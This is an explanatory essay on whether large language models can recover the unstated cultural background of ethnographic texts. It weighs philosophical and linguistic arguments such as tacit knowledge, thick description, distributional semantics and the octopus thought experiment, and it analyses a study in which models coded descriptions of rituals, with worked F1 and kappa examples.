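# Can large language models recover the cultural knowledge that texts leave unstated?

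## What is implicit cultural knowledge, and what is claimed about language models?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn mainly by predicting the next word, over trillions of words from books, articles and websites. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every "token", which is a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make the word the writer actually used more probable. Further training, much of it based on people's ratings of answers, turns the model into an assistant.

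Predicting the next word can require cultural knowledge as well as grammar. Given the fragment "The family was sitting shiva, so someone had covered the ...", a reader who knows nothing of shiva, the Jewish week of mourning after a burial, might guess "food". A model that has learned from enough accounts of Jewish mourning will give "mirrors" a large share of the probability. The model does not have to explain why mirrors are covered, and a novelist writing for Jewish readers would probably not explain it either.

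The mirrors are a small example of implicit cultural knowledge, which is background that members of a culture share and that a text relies on without stating. It includes what a ritual is for, what a symbol stands for, and whether a threat is a joke. Language models learn from written text, so it is an open question how much of this unstated background they can supply.

Some of this background goes unstated only because nobody needed to state it, and some because it is hard or impossible to put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) began from the observation that people know things they cannot tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, even if her theory of it is mistaken. Polanyi thought the same of recognition. We can pick out a friend's face, though any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Medical students can read the symptoms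 of a disease in a textbook, but the reading is useless to them until they learn to apply it to patients.

His explanation was that we rely on the details to attend to the whole, and cannot attend to both at once. If you say the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, the word seems to lose its meaning. He thought tacit knowledge could be described in part. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, but he held that they are always incomplete, because the learner must still find the knack of putting the acts together.

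"Tacit knowledge" has more than one sense, and Polanyi's is the one that matters for culture. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in the philosopher Martin Davies's sense, which concerns the causal structure behind a system's behaviour. A model could have tacit knowledge of that sort and still lack everything a doctor picks up by working on the wards.

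Anthropologists also deal with unstated knowledge, since their job is to write down for strangers what insiders leave unsaid. They do this in an ethnography, a description of a people's life based on long fieldwork among them. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, argued that ethnography is distinguished by "thick description", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle along with the following example. Two boys quickly close their right eyes. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy parodies the wink to amuse his friends. A camera would record the same movement each time, and a thin description reports only that movement. A thick description explains what each boy is doing, which depends on a public code in which closing one eye counts as a signal.

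Geertz then gave a real case from his field notes. In the Moroccan highlands in 1912, Berber raiders robbed a Jewish trader named Cohen and killed two of his visitors. Cohen went out with a sheikh and a small armed party and stole sheep from the raiders' tribe. The owners rode up ready to fight, saw who the thieves were, and negotiated instead, and Cohen came away with five hundred sheep. These events are baffling unless the reader knows about the *mezrag*, the trade pact that tied Cohen to the sheikh, and the *'ar*, a claim to several times the value of stolen goods. Cohen stole the sheep to lodge that claim. When he told his story to the French officers who then ruled the area, they did not believe him and locked him up as a spy.

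The officers had trouble even though they understood the words. Geertz quotes Wittgenstein's remark that a traveller can master a country's language and still find its people an enigma. A language model, whose great strength is language, may have the same problem. Yet Geertz also insisted that "culture is public because meaning is". He rejected the view that culture is a set of contents in people's heads, and located meaning in what people do in front of each other. Public actions leave traces, some of them in writing, so a model trained on text has more to work with than it would if culture were a private code. Geertz himself was unimpressed by the suggestion that "computer engineering" would let anyone understand people without knowing them.

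### Four kinds of unstated knowledge

Whether a model can fill a gap in a text depends on why the gap is there.

Often the missing background is stated in other texts. Geertz pointed out that finished ethnographies supply most of what the reader needs before they describe an event. A paragraph about the event, taken out of the book, lacks that background, but the rest of the book still contains it. Similarly, the anthropologist Edvard Westermarck had defined the *'ar* in print as "a conditional curse". Models are well suited to filling gaps like this. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes them as a way to access information that other people have created, like earlier technologies such as writing, print and Internet search. A model can still fail if its training text lacked the relevant book or if it does not connect the book with the passage.

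Other knowledge is never stated in writing but shapes what people write. A community might avoid naming the recently dead, for example, without anyone ever recording the rule. In its letters, a person's name would disappear after the funeral and return some years later, with phrases like "the old man from the mill" used in between. A patient reader of a thousand letters could work out the rule. Next-word prediction would also reward a model for tracking it, whether or not the model could state it. Formal arguments and experiments can both help establish how much knowledge of this kind text can carry.

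Another kind of knowledge is absent from all text and has left no usable trace even in the wording. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe an example from physics. Scientists who tried to build an early type of gas laser from circuit diagrams naturally stood a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Groups with a working laser mounted the capacitor upside down just above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential. Newcomers who spent time with those groups copied the arrangement without needing to understand why it mattered. Physicists later explained the difference in writing, in terms of inductance. Knowledge can therefore leave this category. A ritual's purpose can also be recorded, if someone who knows it tells an ethnographer in time.

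Finally, in some cases there is no single fact to recover. The boy who winked knows that he winked, but two competent elders may disagree about what a mask means, and no further fact would settle the disagreement. Geertz called ethnographic assertions "essentially contestable", a phrase he took from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, and he expected anthropology to progress more by refining its debates than by reaching consensus. A model that gives one confident answer in such a case has made a mistake, even if its answer matches one elder's account.

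### The weak claim and the strong claim

Much of the present discussion was prompted by a claim in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, January 2026). The researchers had seven models code descriptions of rituals by assigning them to fixed categories, such as "dancing present" or "dancing absent", and found the results too poor for unsupervised use. As a possible explanation, they suggested that understanding a ritual often takes background knowledge about cosmology (a people's account of how the world is ordered, with its gods, spirits and forces), social structure and symbolic meaning. They wrote that ethnographies rarely make this background explicit and that it "may not be recoverable from surface-level language patterns alone".

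They offered this as a possible explanation, in a paragraph on factors "beyond those examined here", and did not test it. Testing it would have required, for instance, comparing rituals whose background is in print somewhere with those whose background is not. The same paragraph gives rival explanations, including training text that is mostly Western and in English, and the archaic vocabulary of older ethnographies. Any of these could produce the same errors.

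The sentence is also ambiguous. "Surface-level language patterns" might mean regularities in how words occur together, in which case the claim depends on whether models learn only those. The phrase might also mean anything a program could learn from text. It helps to split the claim in two.

The weak claim is that current models read such material poorly, so a better model could make it false. Goodall and colleagues' results support the claim for the models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

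The strong claim is that no model that learns from text alone, however large, could recover this background. No number of failures by existing models would establish that. A model that explains the *'ar* correctly may only have learned about it from Westermarck's writing, which is consistent with the strong claim. Success on background that no one had written down would count against it.

The strong claim is also difficult to apply to the coding of rituals, because the human coders worked from written descriptions too. Anything they added to those descriptions came from their training, their other reading and a lifetime among people. The strong claim requires that the crucial knowledge came from living among people, but the study doesn't separate that source from the other two.

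Collins and Thorne come closest to defending the strong claim, though for science rather than ritual. Their main case is a study in which Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, sent some of them a competently written paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. They recognised it as fringe work and declined to pursue it, because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was off, and it looked like a typical anti-relativity paper of an outdated kind. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists acquire this judgement by talking within small, closed groups of experts, and that language models have no access to those conversations.

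They concede that a model might "stumble on" similar criteria from written sources, since fringe ideas carry little weight in the published record. The model would then have recovered, from patterns of wording, knowledge that no sentence states. But they argue that such a statistical filter would reject every radical new idea along with the crank ones, whereas physicists pay attention to ideas just outside what is considered acceptable.

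This is a fair point about the research frontier, but it is less convincing as evidence of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. The physicists told Collins seven of the eight reasons on his list when he asked, and he has since published them, so much of this knowledge was merely unwritten. How to weigh the reasons in a new case may remain tacit. Collins and Thorne also leave open the possibility that machines could acquire such knowledge. They allow that models could soon learn from speech, and even imagine placing one inside an expert community, though they think that learning from speech takes structured exposure like that of an apprenticeship.

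They warn that when a newer model passes any test of cultural knowledge that an older one failed, the reason may be that people have since written the answer down. Improvement over time is therefore poor evidence against the strong claim unless the testers know what was in print.

A different objection is often confused with these two. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries oppose using generative AI in methods that require "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". Their first reason, as listed in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), is that generative AI is incapable of meaning-making. *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* (Goh, 2026) answers that this contradicts what researchers find when they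 use the tools carefully. *Should generative AI be used in reflexive qualitative research?* disputes the blanket exclusion because "generative AI" covers many different models, some of which scholars can run and configure themselves. No test score will settle the argument, because the letter's position is that a person must do the interpreting, and that objection would still apply to a model that named the purpose of every ritual correctly.

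### F1 and Cohen's kappa

Test scores are relevant to the weak claim, and researchers often use two measures. The F1 score compares a model's labels with labels taken as correct, usually those of a human expert. Suppose 20 of 100 rituals include dancing, and a model labels 30 as including dancing, 15 of them correctly.

| | Dancing present | Dancing absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model flags it | 15 | 15 | 30 |
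| Model does not flag it | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right: 15 out of 30, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the real cases that it finds: 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (0.50 × 0.75) / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a model gains little by flagging every ritual. In this example, that would give perfect recall but a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of only 0.33. Accuracy would be misleading because the model in the table classifies 80 out of 100 rituals correctly, but so does a program that never flags dancing and has an F1 of zero. This problem is usual because most features that anthropologists code are absent from most rituals.

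Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, treating neither as correct, and subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 rituals as containing some feature, and 5 of those are the same rituals. They agree on 5 presences and 85 absences, which is 90%. But two people marking 10 rituals each at random would on average agree on 82%, since 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is the part of the remaining room for agreement that the coders actually filled:

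kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The gap between raw agreement and kappa can be wider in practice. Goodall and colleagues' human coders agreed 93.5% of the time on whether people marched in step, but their kappa was 0.37.

A model's F1 cannot be compared directly with the kappa between two people, because the scales differ even though both have a maximum of 1. If two coders each mark 50 of 100 rituals and have 25 of those in common, their kappa is zero, meaning they agree no more than chance would predict, yet scoring one coder against the other gives an F1 of 0.50. F1 also presupposes a right answer. Where competent readers differ and no fact settles the question, it measures only how closely a model matches whoever supplied the labels.

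## Can patterns of wording carry knowledge that no sentence states?

A patient reader of a community's letters could work out an unwritten rule against naming people who have recently died. How much cultural knowledge can be inferred this way is partly a theoretical question, which linguists were debating long before chatbots existed.

The optimistic view is known as the distributional hypothesis, which holds that the contexts in which a word appears carry information about its meaning. Zellig Harris defended a version in 1954, proposing that data on which sentences occur together could support a theory of meaning. J. R. Firth's 1957 version is the one people quote, "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". For example, someone who reads that a *blick* had gone cold, that it needed more sugar, and that Anna spilled hers on the keyboard will guess that a blick is a hot drink, though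 none of those sentences defines the word.

### Cultural dimensions in word vectors

Sociologists have applied the hypothesis to culture. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) used word embeddings, which are older and simpler than today's language models. An embedding gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. "Doctor" and "lawyer" end up with similar vectors if both tend to occur near "work" and "job", even if no text mentions them together.

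The differences between vectors turn out to be informative too. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", you land close to "queen". So "man" minus "woman" is roughly a step in the direction of masculinity. Any single pair of words gives a noisy estimate of that direction, so Kozlowski and colleagues averaged several:

gender dimension = average of (man − woman), (he − she), (him − her), ...

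They measured the gender connotation of "tennis" by taking the cosine of the angle between its vector and this dimension. A positive value means the word leans masculine, a negative value means it leans feminine, and a value near zero means it leans neither way. They built dimensions for class and race in the same way, from pairs such as "rich" and "poor".

They then compared the results with people's ratings. In 2016 and 2017, 398 Americans recruited online rated 59 items, including foods, sports, occupations and first names, on scales from 0 to 100. Respondents were asked, for example, how masculine a steak is. For gender, the ratings and the vectors agreed well, with a correlation of 0.88 for an embedding trained on 100 billion words of news (1 would be perfect agreement). For class, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.60 across four embeddings. For race, the correlation was 0.70 with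 news but only 0.17 with digitised books, perhaps because many of the books were technical.

The vector for "steak" mostly reflects passages that don't discuss gender, although some people have surely written that steak is masculine. Its masculine association is therefore decent evidence that wording carries associations nobody states. These associations reflect what people believe, whether or not history supports it. African American artists in Detroit helped create techno, yet techno fell towards the white end of the race dimension in both the survey and the news embedding.

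This knowledge is also limited. The researchers had to choose the dimension in advance, and they got only a position along it. A reader could learn from this that opera is associated with wealth, but not whether a character who hums an aria at a union meeting is showing off or joking.

It is also hard to tell whose associations a large language model has learned. With the older method, researchers knew whose writing they had used. *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, by Nelson and Einhorn, describes an embedding that Nelson had trained on nineteenth-century narratives from the American South. In it, Black and white women were both closer than men to the vocabulary of the home, but Black women were closer to the vocabulary of the economy and white women to that of high culture. Large language models are trained on the writing of many groups mixed together, and Nelson and Einhorn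 doubt that researchers can yet separate the groups' perspectives. Training a model on a restricted body of text is an imperfect remedy. Talkie-1930, which was trained only on texts up to 1930, often seems to reflect the assumptions of a few decades earlier.

This matters for rituals because, to interpret white cloth at a funeral, a model needs to know what the people holding the funeral associate with white. An average of the associations of everyone who has written about white helps little, even if it includes theirs.

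### What people leave out

Another argument for recovery is that speakers mostly avoid contradicting themselves or telling listeners what they already know, so which sentences follow one another depends on what the sentences mean. A model that predicts this perfectly would have to track some of that meaning. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, was among those who suggested that a model could learn about meaning in this way.

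Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned the suggestion into a theorem. It concerns entailment: one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true. They imagined "Gricean" speakers, after the philosopher Paul Grice, who are more likely to say something the more it tells the listener and less likely the more it costs to say (because it is long, for instance). Their listeners take in everything, so repetition is pure waste. An ideal language model knows the exact probability of every text that such speakers would produce. For this model, *x* entails *y* if and only if

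p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

Here p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with *x* followed by *y*. The dollar sign marks the end of a text, so p(x$) is the probability that someone says *x* and stops.

The right-hand side measures how often people say *y* twice, compared with saying it once and stopping. The second *y* conveys nothing new, so this ratio depends only on how much effort *y* takes to say. The left-hand side measures how often people add *y* after *x*, compared with stopping after *x*. If the two sides are equal, adding *y* after *x* conveys no more than repeating *y* does, so *x* already conveyed *y*.

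Take *x* to be "I have two cats" and *y* to be "I have a cat", and suppose that a large collection of texts by these speakers gave the following (invented) counts:

| Text | Count |
| --- | --- |
| "I have two cats." and nothing more | 4,000 |
| "I have two cats. I have a cat." | 40 |
| "I have a cat." and nothing more | 2,000 |
| "I have a cat. I have a cat." | 20 |

The left-hand side is 40 / 4,000 = 0.01 and the right-hand side is 20 / 2,000 = 0.01, so having two cats entails having a cat. In the reverse order, "I have a cat. I have two cats." gives the listener new information, so it might occur 200 times, making the left-hand side 200 / 2,000 = 0.1. If "I have two cats. I have two cats." occurs 20 times, the right-hand side is 20 / 4,000 = 0.005. The sides differ, so we can conclude that having a cat does not entail having two, even though no text in the collection explains how the two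 sentences are related.

Counting how often texts actually occur would be impractical for this purpose. Merrill and colleagues estimated that four-word sentences would require about 10 billion training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 learned from, and that ten-word sentences would require about ten million times more. A language model can estimate the probability of texts it has never seen, but they doubted that the models of 2022 would do it well enough. Almost nobody writes "I have a cat. I have a cat.", so training does little to make a model's probability estimate for that text accurate.

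The follow-up was a surprise. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, ran the test on ordinary English sentences, using models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It identified entailment well above chance, and generally did so better with better models, but only after they turned it upside down. Sentences that followed from what came before were more likely than other continuations, when the theory predicted that they would be less likely. (Pairs involving "and" and "or" did follow the original theory.)

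People seem to repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. In six collections of text, including Wikipedia, news and restaurant reviews, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five sentences before them. For Gricean speakers, the figure should be at most about 0.001%. Many of the sentences that followed were repetitions, and others were summaries or conclusions. One reviewer complained at length about watery oysters and then wrote, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." The researchers suspect that writers state conclusions because a good explanation makes a conclusion easy to take in. They acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could also have reversed the test's result.

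So the scores contained the information, but the researchers learned which way to read them only by comparing them with pairs that humans had already labelled. Anyone trying to extract cultural knowledge from a model's probabilities will probably face the same problem.

Entailment is also very different from the purpose of a ritual. "The family is sitting shiva" does not entail that someone has covered the mirrors, since some families don't cover them. A more general theorem in the 2022 paper comes closer to the question. Merrill and colleagues proved that an ideal model's probabilities determine any relation of meaning between sentences, provided every difference in that relation changes the probability of some text. The proof gives no method for extracting the answer, and there may not be a computable one. The condition is still useful for thinking about culture. Text contains some evidence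 of a piece of background if that background affects what people write, and none if it doesn't.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and something outside language that a speaker uses it to communicate, and text contains only the expressions.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the surface, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say that in similar places,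 and A may well be satisfied. But when a bear attacks and A, who has a couple of sticks, begs for advice, the octopus can't give any.

Bender and Koller held that helping A takes an accurate mapping between words and things in the world, which a system trained only on text has no way to learn. When they put the bear problem to GPT-2 in late 2019, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice, which counts against the argument, though they are not a perfect test because people's ratings of answers have shaped them too. Still, their success suggests that the story depends heavily on the octopus having heard only two people's chit-chat, whereas the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears. Bender and Koller anticipated this objection and replied that the quantity of text doesn't matter, because people always have new things to say and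 the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. Their reply is much less convincing if the octopus can generalise instead of memorising.

Other philosophers and linguists have been more cautious. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Potts, Icard and colleagues found it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but knew of no definitive reason to rule it out.

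More importantly for cultural background, the octopus argument would rule out little even if it were sound. Bender and Koller considered translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without example translations. They wrote that if these systems became as accurate as those trained on paired examples, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggested that perhaps accurate translation does not require understanding. One could equally suggest that explaining why mirrors are covered does not require understanding. A model might then supply the right background for every ritual ever described and still, by their definition, have learned no meaning. The argument therefore does not establish the separate claim that such background is unrecoverable.

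The argument is stronger when the missing knowledge concerns a particular person's intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the standing meaning of an expression from what a speaker intends by it on an occasion. A dictionary can help with standing meaning, but whether a boy winked or parodied a wink depends on his intention, and a model has only a description to go on. A human reader of the same ethnography also has only the description of the boy, though she has winked at people herself.

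Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025), in *Meta-Cultural Competence*, add more people to the islands. Two pairs of friends, each with its own history and style, now share the telegraph, and the octopus learns to imitate both pairs. Then a third pair arrives, and one of them asks to speak to her friend on the other island. The octopus has never seen a message between these two.

The octopus could deny that the friend is there, which means refusing to serve anyone new. It could bluff using the patterns it knows, but the newcomer may then conclude that the shipwreck has damaged her friend's mind. Saha and colleagues compare this bluffing to how models make more things up about cultures that are poorly represented in their training. The octopus could also set aside fixed periods for listening, much as developers retrain models on collections of cultural data, but newcomers arrive at unpredictable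 times. Saha and colleagues favour an octopus that notices when a conversation is unfamiliar, keeps it going and learns from it quickly. They call this ability meta-cultural competence, a term borrowed from research on intercultural communication. It includes awareness of how much a practice varies, and skill in explaining what one does not know and asking about it.

They propose measuring awareness of variation by testing whether a model becomes more certain when it is told the country. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right, so a model should be unsure of the side before it knows the country and surer afterwards. In a demonstration with 25 questions about five countries, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, often failed to do this. Naming the country reduced its uncertainty on 48% of questions for India and the United States and on only 24% for Iran.

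Saha and colleagues say this was a small demonstration, but the idea is sensible. A model would need to detect gaps in its cultural knowledge rather than cover every culture. Asking questions works well in a chat, but with field notes from 1912 there is often nobody left to ask, and the most a model can do is flag its uncertainty.

### The obvious goes unwritten

If people do not write down what everyone knows, a system that learns from writing will get a distorted picture of the world. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme named this problem reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). In their counts from web text, "murdered" was several times as common as "breathed", so anyone judging by word counts would conclude that people are murdered more often than they breathe. Writers also seldom mention that a dog has four legs, but they may well mention that a dog has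 three.

Cultural background looks especially hard to learn from text, since by definition insiders don't need to state it. One reply is that writers do mention the obvious when something disturbs it. A character's remark that nobody has covered the mirrors makes sense only if covering them is the custom. Writers also explain their customs to children, converts and tourists. And a language model predicts words in context rather than just counting them, so it can learn that "he was still breathing" belongs in accounts of accidents and that breathing is otherwise taken for granted.

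A bolder answer, based on the entailment theorem, is that omissions are also evidence. Gricean speakers avoid saying what their listeners already know, so an ideal model could infer that knowledge from what the speakers leave out.

But people also avoid saying things that are false. If a village's letters never mention river spirits, the villagers may take the spirits for granted, or they may never have heard of them. Finding out which is true requires other evidence, such as a letter about leaving food on the riverbank. A large and varied record is likely to contain some, but a single missionary's report may not. The formal test has a similar weakness. In an erratum, which Merrill and colleagues describe in the 2024 paper, the original researchers acknowledged that the test can wrongly report entailment when the second sentence almost contradicts the first.

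### A proof about hidden values

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) adds a mathematical argument to the pessimistic side. It starts from an objection to Bender and Koller. Computer code often includes checks, such as a line asserting that x equals 3, and programmers generally write checks that come out true. A system that reads enough code could use these checks to learn what the rest of the code does. Sentences may play a similar role in ordinary language, because people tend to say what they believe.

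To see how far this could go, the researchers imagined a learner with a better source of information than text. The learner can pick any two expressions and any context, and find out whether the expressions have the same value there.

If each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, the learner can succeed. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value, and uses that string's position in the list to represent the value. Two expressions get the same number exactly when they mean the same, though the learner still can't determine what they refer to.

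If values can change with context, the learner can fail. Suppose the languages in a family are identical except for a secret number, which may be infinite. In each language, one expression is true when a given number is smaller than the secret one. The learner tries 5, then 100, then a million, and the expression is true every time. The secret number could be infinite, or it could be a million and one. However many questions the learner asks, some language always fits all the answers so far but differs on a later question.

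A social rule could have this form. Suppose a community treats an insult as a joke between cousins up to a certain degree of kinship, and as an offence beyond it. A reader has seen the insult taken as a joke among first, second and third cousins, and now meets a pair of fourth cousins. She cannot tell from what she has read whether the insult would offend them.

But the result is less alarming than it sounds, as kinship also shows. People keep track of only so many degrees of cousin, and the researchers point out that if the numbers have an upper limit, the learner can find the secret one quickly by halving the remaining range with each question. The proof also counts a single error in one context as failure. Human apprentices learn from finitely many examples too, and we still say they have learned even though they might misjudge a case they have never met.

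Merrill and colleagues say they have proved nothing about natural languages, although they expect these to be harder than code. The learner in the 2021 proof can also only test whether expressions are equal, whereas the ideal model of 2022 has the probability of every text. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that the answer depends on what kinds of traces meaning leaves in text. No theorem can establish what traces the meaning of a ritual leaves.

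### Three levels of a symbol's meaning

The anthropologist Victor Turner, who studied the Ndembu of what is now Zambia, divided the problem more practically. In *The Forest of Symbols* (1967), he distinguished three levels of a symbol's meaning: what insiders say it means (exegetical), what they do with it (operational), and how it relates to other symbols (positional).

His best-known example is the milk tree, which oozes white sap when cut and is central to a girl's puberty ritual. Ndembu women told him that it stood for breast milk, the tie between mother and child, and the unity of the Ndembu. During the ritual, though, they danced around the tree taunting the men, kept the girl's mother away from her, and competed village against village for the food that the mother brought out. They did not mention these conflicts when they explained the tree. At the positional level, the milk tree's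 white sap contrasts with the mukula tree's red gum, which the Ndembu associate with blood.

Text can carry what insiders find easy to say, as long as somebody asked them and wrote down the answer. A model trained on Turner's writing can repeat all of the women's explanations.

What people do with a symbol is harder to learn from text. Insiders writing about the milk tree might give only the official account, so a model trained on their writing alone could miss the conflicts that Turner saw in person. But once an observer has described the behaviour in enough detail, a reader can notice that it doesn't match the official account, and in principle a model can too.

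Relations among symbols are the most promising case, because they are closest to what a model already learns. The white of the milk tree gets part of its significance from where white and red appear across dozens of Ndembu rituals, which is a distributional pattern in almost exactly Firth's sense. But this pattern belongs to Ndembu ritual, and a model trained on millions of pages about white wedding dresses and a few hundred about the Ndembu may have learned the associations white has at weddings instead.

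### Are symbols a code?

Dan Sperber rejected the assumption behind all of this, that a symbol has a meaning to find. In *Rethinking Symbolism* (1975), he argued that symbols are not a code that pairs each item with a message. He thought that an insider's explanation of a symbol is more symbolic material to interpret, rather than a key to the symbol. For example, the statement that the milk tree "is" the unity of the Ndembu is almost as puzzling as the tree itself.

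Sperber had worked among the Dorze of Ethiopia. They told him that the leopard is a Christian animal and observes the fasts of the Ethiopian church, yet they guarded their livestock just as carefully on fast days. They plainly did not hold this belief as they held ordinary beliefs about leopards, and Sperber doubted that it was a coded message about something else. He argued that people respond to a symbol by searching their memories for whatever might make sense of it, and that culture directs this search without determining what each person finds.

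If he is right, it is a mistake to ask whether a model can recover the meaning of a mask, because the mask has no hidden meaning. That undermines both a model's confident explanation of what the mask stands for and the pessimistic view that its symbolic meaning is beyond the model's reach.

Structuralists would reply that meaning lies in the relations among symbols, and that there is no message behind them. Ferdinand de Saussure, the linguist who founded the tradition, held that a sign gets its value from its differences from other signs, and the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss extended the idea to myth. A language model learns these relations. Kozlowski and colleagues drew the connection with Saussure for word embeddings, in which "boy" has meaning only through its position relative to "man", "girl", "child" and other words. *Is the Machine Surpassing Humans?* (2024), an article on liturgy,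 argues that language models call for a reappraisal of Saussure. Shalizi (2026) reaches a related view by another route, arguing in *Aware of All Internet Traditions* that much of human culture is formulaic, that formulas are traditions, and that generative AI mechanises them.

Sperber admired Lévi-Strauss for showing that symbols are systematically organised, but he thought that this organisation did not make them a language or explain what people do with them. A model might place the leopard perfectly among the other animals in Dorze talk without helping to explain why anyone says that it fasts. Saha and colleagues note that structural anthropology has had much less success than structural linguistics, and they think culture varies more than language and shows fewer common patterns. The structuralist reply seems strongest for relations that recur throughout a people's texts and weakest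 for what a symbol brings to mind in a particular person.

### Which kinds of knowledge the arguments reach

None of the objections shows that a model must fail when another text states the missing background. Bender and Koller can argue that a model that retrieves the reason for covering mirrors does not understand it, but the model can still retrieve it. Although reporting bias makes such statements rarer, the ones that exist are still useful.

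The dispute is over unstated knowledge that shapes what people write. The word vectors show that models can recover some of it, at least broad connotations in a heavily documented culture, and the entailment results show how omissions can also be informative. But text may not provide enough evidence, because reporting bias means that an omission can have two explanations, and the 2021 proof shows that a rule can change just beyond the last recorded case. Both problems are worse for peoples with little written record.

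Language models cannot recover knowledge that leaves no trace in any text, so the strong claim is correct about such knowledge. The optimists' own theorem implies the same limit, since it requires differences in meaning to affect what people write. But nobody has shown that the background to most rituals is knowledge of this kind, and Turner's explanations of the milk tree are an obvious counterexample because they are now in print.

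Sperber's objection applies directly where there is no single fact to recover. The entailment theorem doesn't help in these cases because it assumes that all speakers share one fixed set of meanings. Even the survey behind the word vectors averaged the answers of its 398 respondents, which removed their disagreements. Saha and colleagues' proposal fits these cases better, if it is extended from differences between countries to differences between elders. A good model would then spread its probability over several readings of a mask, roughly matching how the elders are divided.

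## What happened when models coded ethnographic accounts of rituals?

Anthropologists who compare rituals across many societies have to turn prose into a table, with a row for each ritual and a column for each feature. Experts usually read ethnographies and code them by hand, which is slow and expensive. The suggestion that background about cosmology may be unrecoverable came from an attempt to use language models for this coding.

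Goodall and colleagues took 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The median excerpt was 653 words long and the longest was nearly 9,000. An expert had already coded the rituals on 115 features for an earlier project. Some features are plain facts, such as whether the ritual is a funeral or whether people dance, while others require judgement, such as rating the participants' emotional arousal from 0 to 5. A new set of codes covered six kinds of synchrony: singing, chanting, praying, marching, dancing, and any other rhythmic movement that people make in unison.

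The researchers prompted the models in three ways: asking about one feature at a time, asking about all the features in a category together (all those to do with purification, say), and repeating the category prompt ten times and taking the most common answer. Because of cost, they used the repeated prompt only on models with open weights. The table gives each model's best F1 from any of these methods.

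| Model | 115 ritual features | 6 synchrony features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3 Instruct (4B) | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct (3B) | 0.18 | 0.33 |

These scores are poor, but the models were picking up something, since a program that always gave the most common answer for each feature would get only 0.02. The paper also reports 0.47 for "the best LLM configuration", but that number is an average of the best score any model achieved on each feature. Getting it in practice would require knowing in advance which model to trust for which feature.

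Most errors were false positives. DeepSeek V3.1, on its best run, found about 64% of what the expert had marked, averaged over features, but only about 36% of its marks matched the expert's. Asking about a whole category at once raised F1 modestly, by 0.01 to 0.07, and repeating the question ten times added less than 0.01.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Model size mattered on the main set of features, where the two smallest models were among the three worst. A stronger model would therefore probably score higher, but how much higher depends on why these seven failed.

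### Explicit and inferred features

The best models scored above 0.60 on features about a ritual's function (whether it is a funeral, an initiation or a ceremony for a newborn) and about movement. They scored below 0.30 on psychological discomfort, arousal and "ritual form". Goodall and colleagues think ethnographers describe the easy features explicitly, while the hard ones require inference and cultural knowledge.

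That is plausible, but the hard features differ from the easy ones in other ways. Most of the 115 features had two options, present or absent, while 15 had several. The odds that a model would detect a feature were about a tenth as high for these 15 as for the others. A model that rates arousal as 3 when the expert chose 4 is marked wrong, just as if it had answered 0. Even a reader who understood the ritual perfectly could lose points by using the scale slightly differently from the expert, so some of the drop on arousal may come from the scale.

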